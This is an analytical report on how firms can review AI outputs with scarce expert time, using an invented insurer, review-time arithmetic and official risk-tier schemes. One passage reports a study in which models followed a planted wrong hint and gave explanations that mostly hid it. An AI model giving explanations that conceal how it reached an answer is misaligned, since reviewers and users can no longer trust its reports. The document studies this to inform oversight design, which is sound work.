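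People with no training in a field may barely be able to tell good answers from bad ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which physicians graded the accuracy of answers from GPT-3. Members of the public, who saw neither the grades nor the source, then called 95 percent of the accurate answers valid, along with 87 percent of the inaccurate ones and 81 percent of answers from real doctors. The eight-point gap between accurate and inaccurate answers is small, although some of the "inaccurate" ones were doubtful rather than plainly wrong, since an answer could count as inaccurate if most physicians marked it "maybe".

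The evidence from law and finance is mostly about which advice people like, so it is less useful for judging whether they can find mistakes in it. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI model than from lawyers. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), by contrast, people rated unlabelled expert financial advice above AI advice on eight of ten measures. The largest difference was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. But *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study, concluded that investors do not necessarily know what good advice is, and that an AI adviser's personality can lead them to trust worse advice.

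### Why good prose is a poor guide

A colleague's muddled writing is often a sign of weak thinking. A language model writes clearly whether or not it is right, so the reviewer loses that clue. Readers without enough expertise depend on such clues most. Osano cites research in which undergraduates judging mathematical proofs relied on format, symbols and apparent authority instead of the logic. An AI judge can have the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. It roughly agreed with the examiners about style but rated the legal reasoning far more highly than they did.

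Relins and Birks go further and argue that a model may be less reliable the more persuasive it is. They cite a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This trade-off may not carry over to an insurer, because a claims tool isn't instructed to persuade anyone. Even if it doesn't, the insurer can't assume that a fluent answer is accurate.

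A model's explanation of its answer can mislead in the same way. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical examination questions to three commercial models and added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74 percent of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85 percent. Without hints, the models answered between 86 and 92 percent of the questions correctly. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time.

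All three models now have successors, and a hint in an examination question is cruder than anything likely to occur at work. But suppose a claims handler mentions in a prompt that the claimant seems to be exaggerating. The model might agree and give medical reasons that had little to do with how it reached that view. A doctor could judge whether those reasons were sound, while the handler could judge only whether they sounded reasonable.

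### Does human review defeat itself?

Relins and Birks draw a radical conclusion from the difficulty of checking. With a narrow model, they argue, reviewers have a separate job. The model produces a score of known accuracy, and the reviewer weighs it against circumstances that the model has no data on. A general-purpose model instead produces the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. For many such tasks, they call human review "conceptually incoherent", on these grounds:

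- To find an error in an analysis, a reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out.
- If the reviewer can do that, the model's contribution is redundant.
- If the reviewer cannot, verifying the output means repeating the work that the model was supposed to save.

A reviewer can often find an error without knowing the right analysis. The claims handler can see that £7,850 is the wrong total without knowing why the wall cracked. Even for the mistake about winter measurements, an engineer only has to see that the inference fails, and can reject the assessment without working out whether the house is still sinking. Relins and Birks are nearly right about omissions and approval, though. Anyone who notices that the willow is missing must already have some idea of what a proper assessment contains. And while one error is enough to reject an assessment, a reviewer who approves it must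 be satisfied that it contains no serious errors, which requires knowing what to look for.

A model can save time even for a reviewer who could do the work alone, because checking a draft can be faster than writing one. Suppose one of the insurer's property experts needs an hour to write an assessment and 12 minutes to check one. If the expert rejects one draft in five and rewrites it from scratch, the average time per assessment is 12 minutes plus a fifth of an hour, or 24 minutes. The saving disappears only when the expert rejects four drafts in five. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's benefit, because a 12-minute check will miss errors that the expert would not have made in an hour of writing.

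The redundancy claim may be true for some work. Krichevsky and colleagues suspect that finding and correcting the errors in a chatbot's draft could sometimes take a doctor longer than writing the answer, which typically takes between 30 minutes and two hours. They did not measure this. According to the consultancy BCG, reviewers who receive an output without supporting evidence can either redo the research, which cancels the saving, or accept the output because it seems about right. BCG expects most to accept it.

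People can also recognise good work that they would have struggled to produce. In a later stage of the *DeepFact* study, AI agents examined the same claims and had to submit evidence whenever they disagreed with the recorded verdict. The experts then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8 to 90.9 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they settle a dispute than when they verify a claim alone. Similarly, the Hannover doctors agreed almost perfectly on which of two answers was better, but poorly on which answers contained a wrong fact. Their preference may partly reflect a dislike of AI, since they could nearly always tell which answer ChatGPT had written. Reviewers at work also usually have only one output to read and nothing to compare it with.

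A reviewer without the expertise can still make partial checks, and the handler's three corrections are useful, but they do not make the assessment safe to act on. They may even do some harm, because the page now has correct arithmetic and a signature, and the next reader could easily assume that someone has checked the engineering too.

The argument also treats each output separately, whereas a firm can review a sample. Suppose an outside engineer works out the right answer independently for 20 of every 1,000 assessments. The model saves nothing on those 20, but the insurer gets a rough idea of how often it goes wrong and keeps the saving on the other 980. Any errors in the 980 go uncaught. Relins and Birks could reply that this supports their claim that firms achieve the promised automation only by relaxing oversight. That is true, but it describes a trade-off, and a firm can relax oversight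 more for a customer newsletter than for an assessment of a cracked wall. Sampling still requires someone who can judge the sample. The insurer employs such people in four fields. In the other six, the argument holds unless the insurer can find an expert elsewhere.

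## How far a firm's expert time stretches

In the four fields where the invented insurer employs experts, the next limit is their time. *Flow-by-Flow* states the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer's time per output and C is the reviewers' total time. If the time needed, V × L, is larger than C, some outputs go unread or reviewers check each one less thoroughly.

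At 12 minutes per check, the insurer's 20,000 weekly outputs would take 4,000 hours, the full working week of 100 people. The 40 hours that its experts can spare are enough for 200 outputs, or 1 percent. The share depends on how long a check takes:

| Minutes per check | Hours needed to check all 20,000 | Outputs checked in 40 hours | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,400 | 12% |
| 5 | 1,667 | 480 | 2.4% |
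| 12 | 4,000 | 200 | 1% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 80 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |

To get through all 20,000, the experts would have to spend about seven seconds on each.

Even 200 checks a week is optimistic, because the 12 minutes don't include corrections. If the experts also rewrite the outputs they reject, and average 24 minutes per output as with the property assessments, they can check only 100 a week.

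Outputs that need approval before they go out arrive unevenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats a reviewing team as a single queue in which tasks arrive at random. The average wait is u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × s, where u is the share of the team's time in use, s is the average length of a check and c measures how much that length varies. For one full-time reviewer with 12-minute checks and c equal to 1, the average wait is 48 minutes if checks fill 80 percent of the reviewer's time and nearly four hours if they fill 95 percent. At 100 percent, the queue grows without limit. A firm that wants prompt approvals therefore has to leave some expert time unused.

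### Why the hours cannot be pooled

An actuary can't review a doctor's report on a neck injury, but the calculation so far has assumed that any of the insurer's 40 expert hours can go to any output. Suppose the outputs are spread evenly over the ten fields, 2,000 in each, and each of the four staffed fields has ten hours to spare. Each staffed field then gets 50 checks a week, or 2.5 percent of its outputs, while the 12,000 outputs in the other six fields get none. A firm therefore has to calculate the share checked separately for each field, because the overall figure of 1 percent doesn't describe any of them.

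Even experts in the same profession can find it hard to do each other's work. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton on about 720,000 software engineers at 655 firms. People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. They may just have been the obvious people to ask, but a reviewer new to the code would have had to learn it first.

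### How long expert checks take

Twelve minutes is a short time for a substantial piece of work. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations to test how well AI models do professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

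In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes ($86 at median wages), while doing the task took 404 minutes ($361). They used these figures to calculate how much time a model would save an expert. In one scenario, the expert has the model try once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's time, plus the review time, plus (1 − w) times the time to do the task, where w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a professional's. In another scenario, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

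| Model | Preferred to a professional's work | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one attempt and review | Speed-up with repeated attempts and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Reviewing the model's work takes up nearly all the time the model saves. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, but with review and rework the expert still spent about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without the model. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer than working alone.

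These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would do better. But even if the expert accepted every output, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. Better models don't necessarily shorten the review. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, points out that checking takes time even when the work is sound, and that more capable models may produce more material to check or lead researchers into fields they know less well.

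The 109 minutes probably overstates the time an experienced reviewer would need, because it comes from each expert's first look at a task and includes comparing several pieces of work. The tasks were also much longer than most of the insurer's. The ratio of review time to task time is a better guide, at 27 percent for these tasks and 20 percent for the insurer's property assessments. At the same median wages, about $47 an hour, checking all of the insurer's outputs would cost roughly $190,000 a week. The GDPval savings leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts labeled about 3 percent of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's as catastrophic.

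### Limits on a reviewer's load

A firm can always get more checks done by allowing less time for each. The US Patent Office gives its examiners less time per application as they are promoted. According to Wasserman, in *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, an examiner of AI patents gets 45.1 hours per application at a junior grade and 23.4 hours at a senior one. Wasserman and Michael Frakes used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The same examiner's grant rate was 13 to 29 percent higher at the senior grade than at the junior grade, after adjusting for experience. The European and Japanese offices were less likely to grant patents for the inventions that senior examiners had approved, which suggests that more of those approvals were mistakes.

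Wasserman's explanation is that the law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time to find grounds for rejection is expected to approve it. Many firms have a similar default, since a reviewer can approve a model's draft with one click but has to give a reason to reject it.

In the United States, people who screen slides of cells for signs of cancer may legally examine at most 100 in 24 hours. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target, according to the regulation quoted in a presentation by ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides, which the department proposes to raise to 100. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine half as many. Laboratories must also set a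 limit for each person based on measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months. When the first semi-automated screening device arrived in 2003, the federal regulator doubled the limit to 200 slides a day for people using it, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

The insurer could adopt a similar rule and cap each reviewer at five outputs an hour, since each check takes 12 minutes. A reviewer who signs off more than that is not doing the full check. The cap adds no capacity, but it prevents the firm from hiding a shortage of reviewers by having them sign off faster.

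### What oversight costs

McKinsey's 2026 article *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable costs, those that rise with each run, of a typical AI customer-service agent in banking. Charges for using the model make up another 20 to 25 percent. Oversight's share of total costs is lower, because the total also includes fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

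McKinsey also expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. At that rate, the invented insurer would check 2,000 to 4,000 outputs a week. This would take 400 to 800 hours, or ten to twenty full-time experts, but the insurer has only 40 hours of expert time a week, the equivalent of one full-time expert.

Another McKinsey article, *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, is more optimistic and says one person can typically supervise 20 or more agents. If 20 agents each finish one piece of work an hour, the supervisor has three minutes for each piece. If each check takes 12 minutes, the supervisor can check five pieces an hour and has to let the other 15 through unchecked.

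### From writing to reviewing

Software firms have the best records of what happens when AI speeds up production, because their systems log who wrote each change and who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output per engineer. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026.

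Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

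Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against the assumption that less human review must mean worse work. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared had caught little. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage, because counting reversals misses many defects and reveals little about how hard the code will be to maintain.

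The result may not carry over to an insurer's other work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in software tend to surface quickly. But a customer who is wrongly refused may never challenge the decision, so a low number of reversed decisions would be weaker evidence of accuracy for an insurer than for a software company.

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied mostly responded to AI coding agents by reviewing more. Woodruff reports that after the firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Approval took 56 percent longer, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff cautions that firms which pay for detailed records of their engineering may be more disciplined than most. Review is much less consistent in the public code that AI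 developers and other large organisations maintain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), about 80 percent of changes without detectable AI use had a human reviewer, compared with less than 30 percent of changes from people operating fleets of agents.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that moving work from authors to reviewers helps an overloaded team only if review and the expected time spent on later repairs add up to less than the time needed to do the work by hand. The insurer's property assessments take 24 minutes with the model and an hour without it. If one assessment in 20 later leads to a dispute that takes eight hours to settle, disputes add an average of 24 minutes per assessment, and the model still saves time. If one in ten does, the total is 72 minutes, and the experts would do better to write the assessments themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo's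 model also predicts that reviewers with a long queue will check fewer drafts, since time spent on one delays all the others. This leads to more disputes, which make the queue longer still.

### Where the next experts come from

Hiring more experts helps for a while. If the insurer doubled its review time to 80 hours a week, it could check 2 percent of its outputs. But if outputs grew by 30 percent a year, the share would fall back to 1 percent after 2.6 years, which *Flow-by-Flow* calculates as ln 2 / ln 1.3. That paper is mainly about patent offices and courts, which can't control how much people submit. An insurer does have that control, and its claims grow only as fast as its business. But its uses of AI may grow much faster, as IAG's rise from none to 92 uses in two years suggests.

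AI may also reduce the supply of experts to hire. A property expert typically learns the job by writing assessments that a senior colleague corrects, and these routine drafts are among the first tasks a firm gives to a model. A trainee who only approves drafts gets less practice at working out an answer. The shift from coding to review in Chen and Stratton's data is consistent with this, though they measured working time, not skill. In research cited by He and colleagues, the ability to check AI-written code remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap. They also cite a paper arguing that sustained reliance on AI can erode such skills, but it offers a conceptual framework and no measurements. Spatola's experiments come closer to testing this. People in them came to rely on direct answers and later missed obvious errors, but the experiments can't show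 what happens over a career.

Some evidence suggests that AI can also bring people back to hands-on work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their code output the most, and many of them had previously written little code. The loss of skill is a plausible risk, but its size is not yet known.

A firm can protect against a future shortage of experts by having trainees do some work without the model, but correcting that work takes time from the same experts who review the model's outputs. If the firm doesn't train people this way, the harm may appear only years later. If the insurer's only motor reviewer retires and nobody has learned the job, the 50 weekly checks of motor claims fall to zero, and motor claims become the insurer's seventh unstaffed field.

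## Sorting use cases into risk tiers

When a firm can check only a small share of its outputs, it matters which ones it checks. Most schemes begin by sorting use cases into risk tiers. Uses in the same tier could do similar harm, so they receive the same level of control. The firm finds and registers its uses, scores each one, assigns it to a tier and attaches controls to the tier. It rescores a use when the use or the model changes. Sorting uses is far less work than sorting outputs. The invented insurer, for example, has 100 uses but produces 20,000 outputs a week.

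### Finding and registering uses

A use-case register is a list of everything a firm uses AI for. The draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published in November 2025 are a good guide to what each entry should contain. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, the details include the use's purpose, the type of model, the data, the other systems it depends on, its risk rating and the people responsible. A firm that is short of experts should also record who can judge the outputs, which for the insurer would be nobody in its six unstaffed fields.

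Tools the firm built are the easiest to register, because a project team can fill in the form. When employees find their own uses for a general assistant, there is no project team to do this. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK's Government Communications, warns that if someone privately uses generative AI to write a report and doesn't check it, the problem may go unnoticed until it becomes a crisis. The toolkit relies on imagined cases, but the team that wrote it also runs an AI assistant that has served more than 200 government organisations.

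The insurer can ask each department what it uses the assistant for and search the assistant's logs for recurring tasks, but it can't register every question. A workable rule is to have one entry for casual help, such as rewording an email, and to require a separate entry once an employee repeats a task regularly or uses an output in a decision about a customer or colleague. Even this rule is hard to enforce, because a manager who asks the assistant whether she can dismiss someone for lateness probably doesn't think of her question as a use case.

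Other uses arrive in software that a firm buys. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, told MAS that third-party AI products change frequently and without notice. It asked MAS to limit the notification rules to general-purpose AI providers that a firm contracts with directly. An insurer that relied on such notices alone would miss a new summarising feature in its claims software. It could instead require notice in all its vendor contracts and have someone read the release notes for each update.

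ASIFMA also warned that requiring a full entry for every use would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal details for the rest. This is sensible as long as every use gets at least a short entry, because someone has to look at a use to know it is low-risk. At 20 minutes each, short entries for all 100 uses would take the insurer about 33 hours.

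ASIFMA's members were also unsure whether several AI agents running on one system would each need an entry. The definition of a use case settles most such questions. Three agents that together prepare the same claims decision need one entry because they serve one purpose. A chat assistant that serves both claims handlers and personnel officers needs at least two entries.

### Scoring a use

Most schemes score some version of five factors. Severity is how much harm a wrong output could do, and reversibility is how easily the firm could undo that harm. The number of people affected matters because a model can repeat a mistake, so one badly worded instruction can spoil every letter it writes. Autonomy is how much the system can do without a person's approval. Reliance is how far the person making a decision depends on the output instead of checking the original material. A claims handler can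 have full authority to decide and still rely entirely on a summary, so autonomy and reliance need separate scores.

The insurer scores each factor from 1 to 3, where 3 is the riskiest. For the number of people, 1 means fewer than 100 a week and 3 means more than 1,000. Three of its uses come out as follows:

| Factor | Summaries of doctors' reports for injury claims | Letters confirming a change of address | Notes of internal meetings |
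|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversibility (3 = hardest to undo) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| People affected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reliance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Tier | High | Middle | Low |

The model sends 1,500 address letters a week without approval, but a mistake in one causes only a small nuisance. It summarises only 60 doctors' reports a week, and a handler decides each claim. But the handler reads the summary instead of the report, so an injured person could lose their compensation if the summary omits a diagnosis. The claimant could complain, but only after learning what the summary left out.

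Both uses total 10, because adding the scores lets many trivial mistakes count as much as a few grave ones. The insurer therefore ignores the total and assigns tiers by rule. A use is high tier if its severity is 3, or if its severity is 2 and any other factor is 3. It is middle tier if its severity is 2 and no other factor is 3, or if its severity is 1 and another factor is 3. All other uses are low tier.

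Rules can also put a use case in the wrong tier. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes rules for sorting the code that AI agents write at banks and other regulated firms. The rules consider four factors: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the firm can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. They are applied in order, and the first that fits decides the tier. Code for a function such as credit approval goes to the strictest tier, and other code that directly affects customers goes to the middle tier. A later rule sends a task to the strictest tier if the information about it is too uncertain, but that rule is never applied to code already placed in the middle tier.

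As a result, a customer-facing change with doubtful information falls in the middle tier, while an internal change with equally doubtful information falls in the strictest. Kang states that raising any risk factor never lowers the tier, but here making a change customer-facing does lower it. Testing for uncertainty first would fix this. The insurer should try any rules of its own on a few awkward cases before relying on them.

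A more common mistake is to let human oversight lower the score that decides how much oversight a use needs. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* summarises the Singapore draft as defining "reliance" to cover both the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. The insurer could therefore name the claims handler as overseer of the medical summaries, score the use lower, and then cite the lower score to justify not hiring a doctor. According to Mondaq, the draft also asks firms to assess both inherent risk (before controls) and residual risk (after controls). To avoid this mistake, a firm should assign the tier by inherent risk and use residual risk to judge whether the controls are enough. The handler's oversight should not lower either rating by much, because the handler has no medical training.

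Scoring severity also takes some knowledge of the field. Suppose an employee asks the model whether the insurer must report a lost laptop to the data protection authority. Someone who doesn't know that EU law generally sets a 72-hour deadline might score a wrong answer as easy to correct. The insurer is most likely to make such mistakes in the six fields where it has no expert. It could pay an outside specialist for an hour or two to score those uses, which costs much less than having the specialist review the outputs.

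### Attaching controls to the tiers

The insurer wants a domain expert to approve every high-tier output before it takes effect. Middle-tier outputs go out without approval, and the experts read some of them. Low-tier uses are subject to general rules, such as a ban on pasting customers' details into the assistant.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends more oversight than this, with a person in the loop for both high- and medium-risk uses and a person on the loop for low-risk ones. The insurer would then need to approve 5,000 outputs a week, which would take 1,000 hours. The paper also gives financial fraud detection as an example of work suited to a person on the loop. That category is too broad for an insurer, because a mistake in ranking claims for the fraud team to examine does much less harm than wrongly refusing a claim on suspicion. The two uses need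 separate entries in the register, even if the same team and model handle both.

Kang varies when people review the code as well as how much they review. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's plan before it writes any code and then authorises the finished code. In the middle tier, a person approves only the finished code, and in the lowest tier automatic monitoring replaces approval. Kang estimates, from a calculation rather than a trial at a firm, that firms would keep 84 to 97 percent of the speed of AI coding under this scheme.

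Some uses belong in no tier because they are illegal. For example, the EU has banned employers from using AI to recognise emotions in the workplace since February 2025, with limited exceptions, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If the insurer's register includes a tool that judges the mood of call-centre staff from their voices, the insurer should take legal advice and probably switch it off, because adding a reviewer would not make it lawful.

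### What tiering does for the insurer

Suppose the insurer's 100 uses sort as follows. The hours are what a 12-minute expert check of every output would take.

| Tier | Use cases | Outputs a week | Hours to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 400 | 80 |
| Middle | 30 | 4,600 | 920 |
| Low | 60 | 15,000 | 3,000 |

Of the 400 high-tier outputs, 300 come from the four staffed fields. Checking them takes 60 hours a week, and the experts have 40. Before tiering, the insurer needed 100 times the hours it had, and it now needs one and a half times those hours for the outputs where an error would do the most harm. One more half-time expert could cover the 20-hour shortfall if the work fell evenly across the four fields.

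The checking work probably won't be spread evenly across specialties, and an underwriter with spare hours can't check fraud cases. So the insurer can complete at most 200 checks, and fewer if the experts also rewrite the outputs they reject.

Using all 40 hours on the high tier would also leave none for the middle tier. If the insurer set aside eight hours for it, its experts could read 40 of the 4,600 middle-tier outputs, but they would then check only 160 high-tier ones. Another 100 high-tier outputs, including the 60 medical summaries, come from unstaffed fields, so nobody at the insurer can review them even if they are sorted into the right tier.

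### Scoring again

A score can go out of date, so the insurer should score a use again when it gets new users or new data, when its outputs start to inform a different decision, or when the system becomes able to take actions. For example, if a software update lets the address-letter tool change customers' payment details as well, its autonomy score stays at 3 but its severity score rises, and the use moves to the high tier.

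A new version of the model may affect all 100 uses on the same day, but it doesn't change how much a wrong medical summary could harm a claimant. The insurer needs to test how often the new version is wrong, but can keep most of the severity and reversibility scores. According to Linklaters, a handbook by the MindForge consortium, which includes banks, insurers and technology companies, recommends reviewing a use before and after it goes live and keeping a record of later changes.

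The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) suggests that banks monitor the conditions under which models they consider immaterial could become material. The insurer could write those conditions into its register. In the entry for meeting notes, for instance, it might require anyone who wants to use the notes in a disciplinary case to have that use scored again.

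Kang makes it easier for a use to move up a risk tier than down. A use moves up immediately after an anomaly, a security incident or a change in its scope. To move down, it needs at least 20 faultless deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5 percent and the compliance department's approval. The asymmetry is sensible, but the evidence required for moving down is weak. Even if 14 percent of deployments were faulty, 20 in a row would be faultless about one time in 20. A low rejection rate is also weak evidence, so the insurer would do better to require a measured catch rate before it relaxes the controls.

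### Four official schemes

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. From 7 October 2027, institutions need a register and a way to assess risks. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. This order makes sense because a firm has to find a use before it can choose controls for it.

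The 2025 draft named three factors: impact, complexity and reliance. Most ASIFMA members objected to making complexity a main factor, arguing that a simple model can seriously harm customers while a complex internal tool may do little harm. A firm with one general-purpose model also can't use the model's complexity to sort its 100 uses, because the model is equally complex in all of them. The complexity of the task might still help, since an agent that takes 40 steps has more chances to go wrong than one that takes two.

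Under the draft, a firm needed the full set of controls if AI was integrated into a business process. ASIFMA pointed out that this could include harmless tools. The final guidelines put more weight on consequences. The Straits Times reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders. The examples are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls.

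The marketing example shows why a firm can't rely on a list of examples. A dull slogan on a leaflet is harmless, but wrongly promising cover for flood damage could mislead thousands of customers. If the model writes both the slogan and the description of the cover, the insurer should put the two uses in different tiers.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is listed in an annex. According to The Legal 500, the list includes recruitment and workforce management, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The high-risk duties apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

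A list is easier to apply than a score, but it leaves gaps. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life insurance but not motor insurance. The Act also exempts a listed use that poses no significant risk, for example because the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless the system profiles people. A system already in service before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm can therefore have a risky use that the Act doesn't treat as high-risk, so it should treat the legal class as a minimum and still do its own scoring.

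Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a long questionnaire about a system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have small, brief and reversible effects, while Level IV decisions have very large, permanent and irreversible ones. The level determines duties such as outside review and notice to the public. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

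The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of those points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A system that scored 55 percent, just inside Level III, would then drop to Level II and no longer need a person to make the final decision. Good safeguards do reduce risk, but counting them in the score can remove the requirement for one of the most important safeguards. Scoring by inherent risk avoids this circular reasoning.

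US bank regulators issued SR 26-2 in April 2026. Under this guidance, a model's materiality depends on what the bank uses it for and on its exposure, meaning how significant its output is to the bank's business decisions. More material models call for more rigorous oversight. The guidance is not enforceable and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general governance rules, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, but they have to work out the tiers themselves.

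The insurer's medical summaries would fare very differently under the four schemes:

| Scheme | Applies to | What sets the level | Summaries of doctors' reports for injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | Consequences, autonomy and other factors | Probably need strict controls, because an error could seriously harm a customer |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Mainly a list of purposes | Probably not high-risk, because assessing an injury claim is not pricing life or health insurance |
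| Canada's directive | Federal departments | A questionnaire | Not covered, because the insurer is a private company |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly large ones | Exposure and purpose | Not covered, because the insurer is not a bank and the model is generative |

### Does risk belong to the use case?

Sorting use cases into risk tiers assumes that a firm can tell from a use case how much harm its outputs might do. Relins and Birks doubt this because they think the stakes depend on where an output goes within the organisation, so nobody can judge them from the tool alone. A police incident summary may seem like a clerical convenience, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether someone at risk needs protection. Government Communications imagines a similar case in which a hurried analyst copies AI research into a briefing, colleagues cite the briefing, and its errors spread through the organisation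 before anyone discovers them.

The same could happen with the insurer's meeting notes. The model might attribute a warning about lateness to the wrong employee, and the error might do no harm until a personnel officer finds the notes six months later and uses them as evidence in a dismissal. The use scored low for risk because its designers considered only the meeting.

Using the notes to dismiss someone is a different use and needs its own entry in the register, since a use case includes the decisions it informs. But this definition only helps if the personnel officer knows that a model wrote the notes and thinks of the register. A label on the notes would help a little, though people lose labels when they copy text into another document.

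If the insurer instead scored every use by the most serious decision its outputs might ever inform, nearly all uses would move to the high tier, because almost any document can end up as evidence. Relins and Birks come close to accepting this for policing, which they suggest treating as high-stakes throughout. With this rule, the insurer would again face the 4,000 hours of checking, so it would have to give up most of its uses, including many that rarely hurt anyone.

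It is better to control serious decisions as well as the model's outputs. Before the insurer refuses a claim or dismisses an employee, it can require the person deciding to read the original documents, whether a person or the model summarised them. If 2 percent of low-tier outputs later influenced a serious decision, that would be 300 outputs a week, and nobody could identify them in advance. The insurer might make only 150 serious decisions in the same week, and it knows when it is making them. The person deciding still has to understand the documents, so this works better for a motor claim than for a medical one.

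This control fails when the model's mistake prevents any decision. Relins and Birks give the example of a system that sorts incoming reports and consistently ranks one category of crime last. Nobody gets round to those reports, so they are never wrongly rejected. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims by urgency should therefore regularly check the ones ranked lowest.

Relins and Birks also argue that many low-stakes uses can matter more together than any single high-stakes one. For the insurer, this is not obviously true in money terms. Suppose 2 percent of outputs are wrong in both tiers, and a mistake costs £5 in the low tier and £5,000 in the high tier. The low tier's 300 mistakes a week would cost £1,500, while the high tier's eight would cost £40,000. Even if a faulty new version of the model raised the low tier's error rate tenfold, that tier's mistakes would cost only £15,000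 a week.

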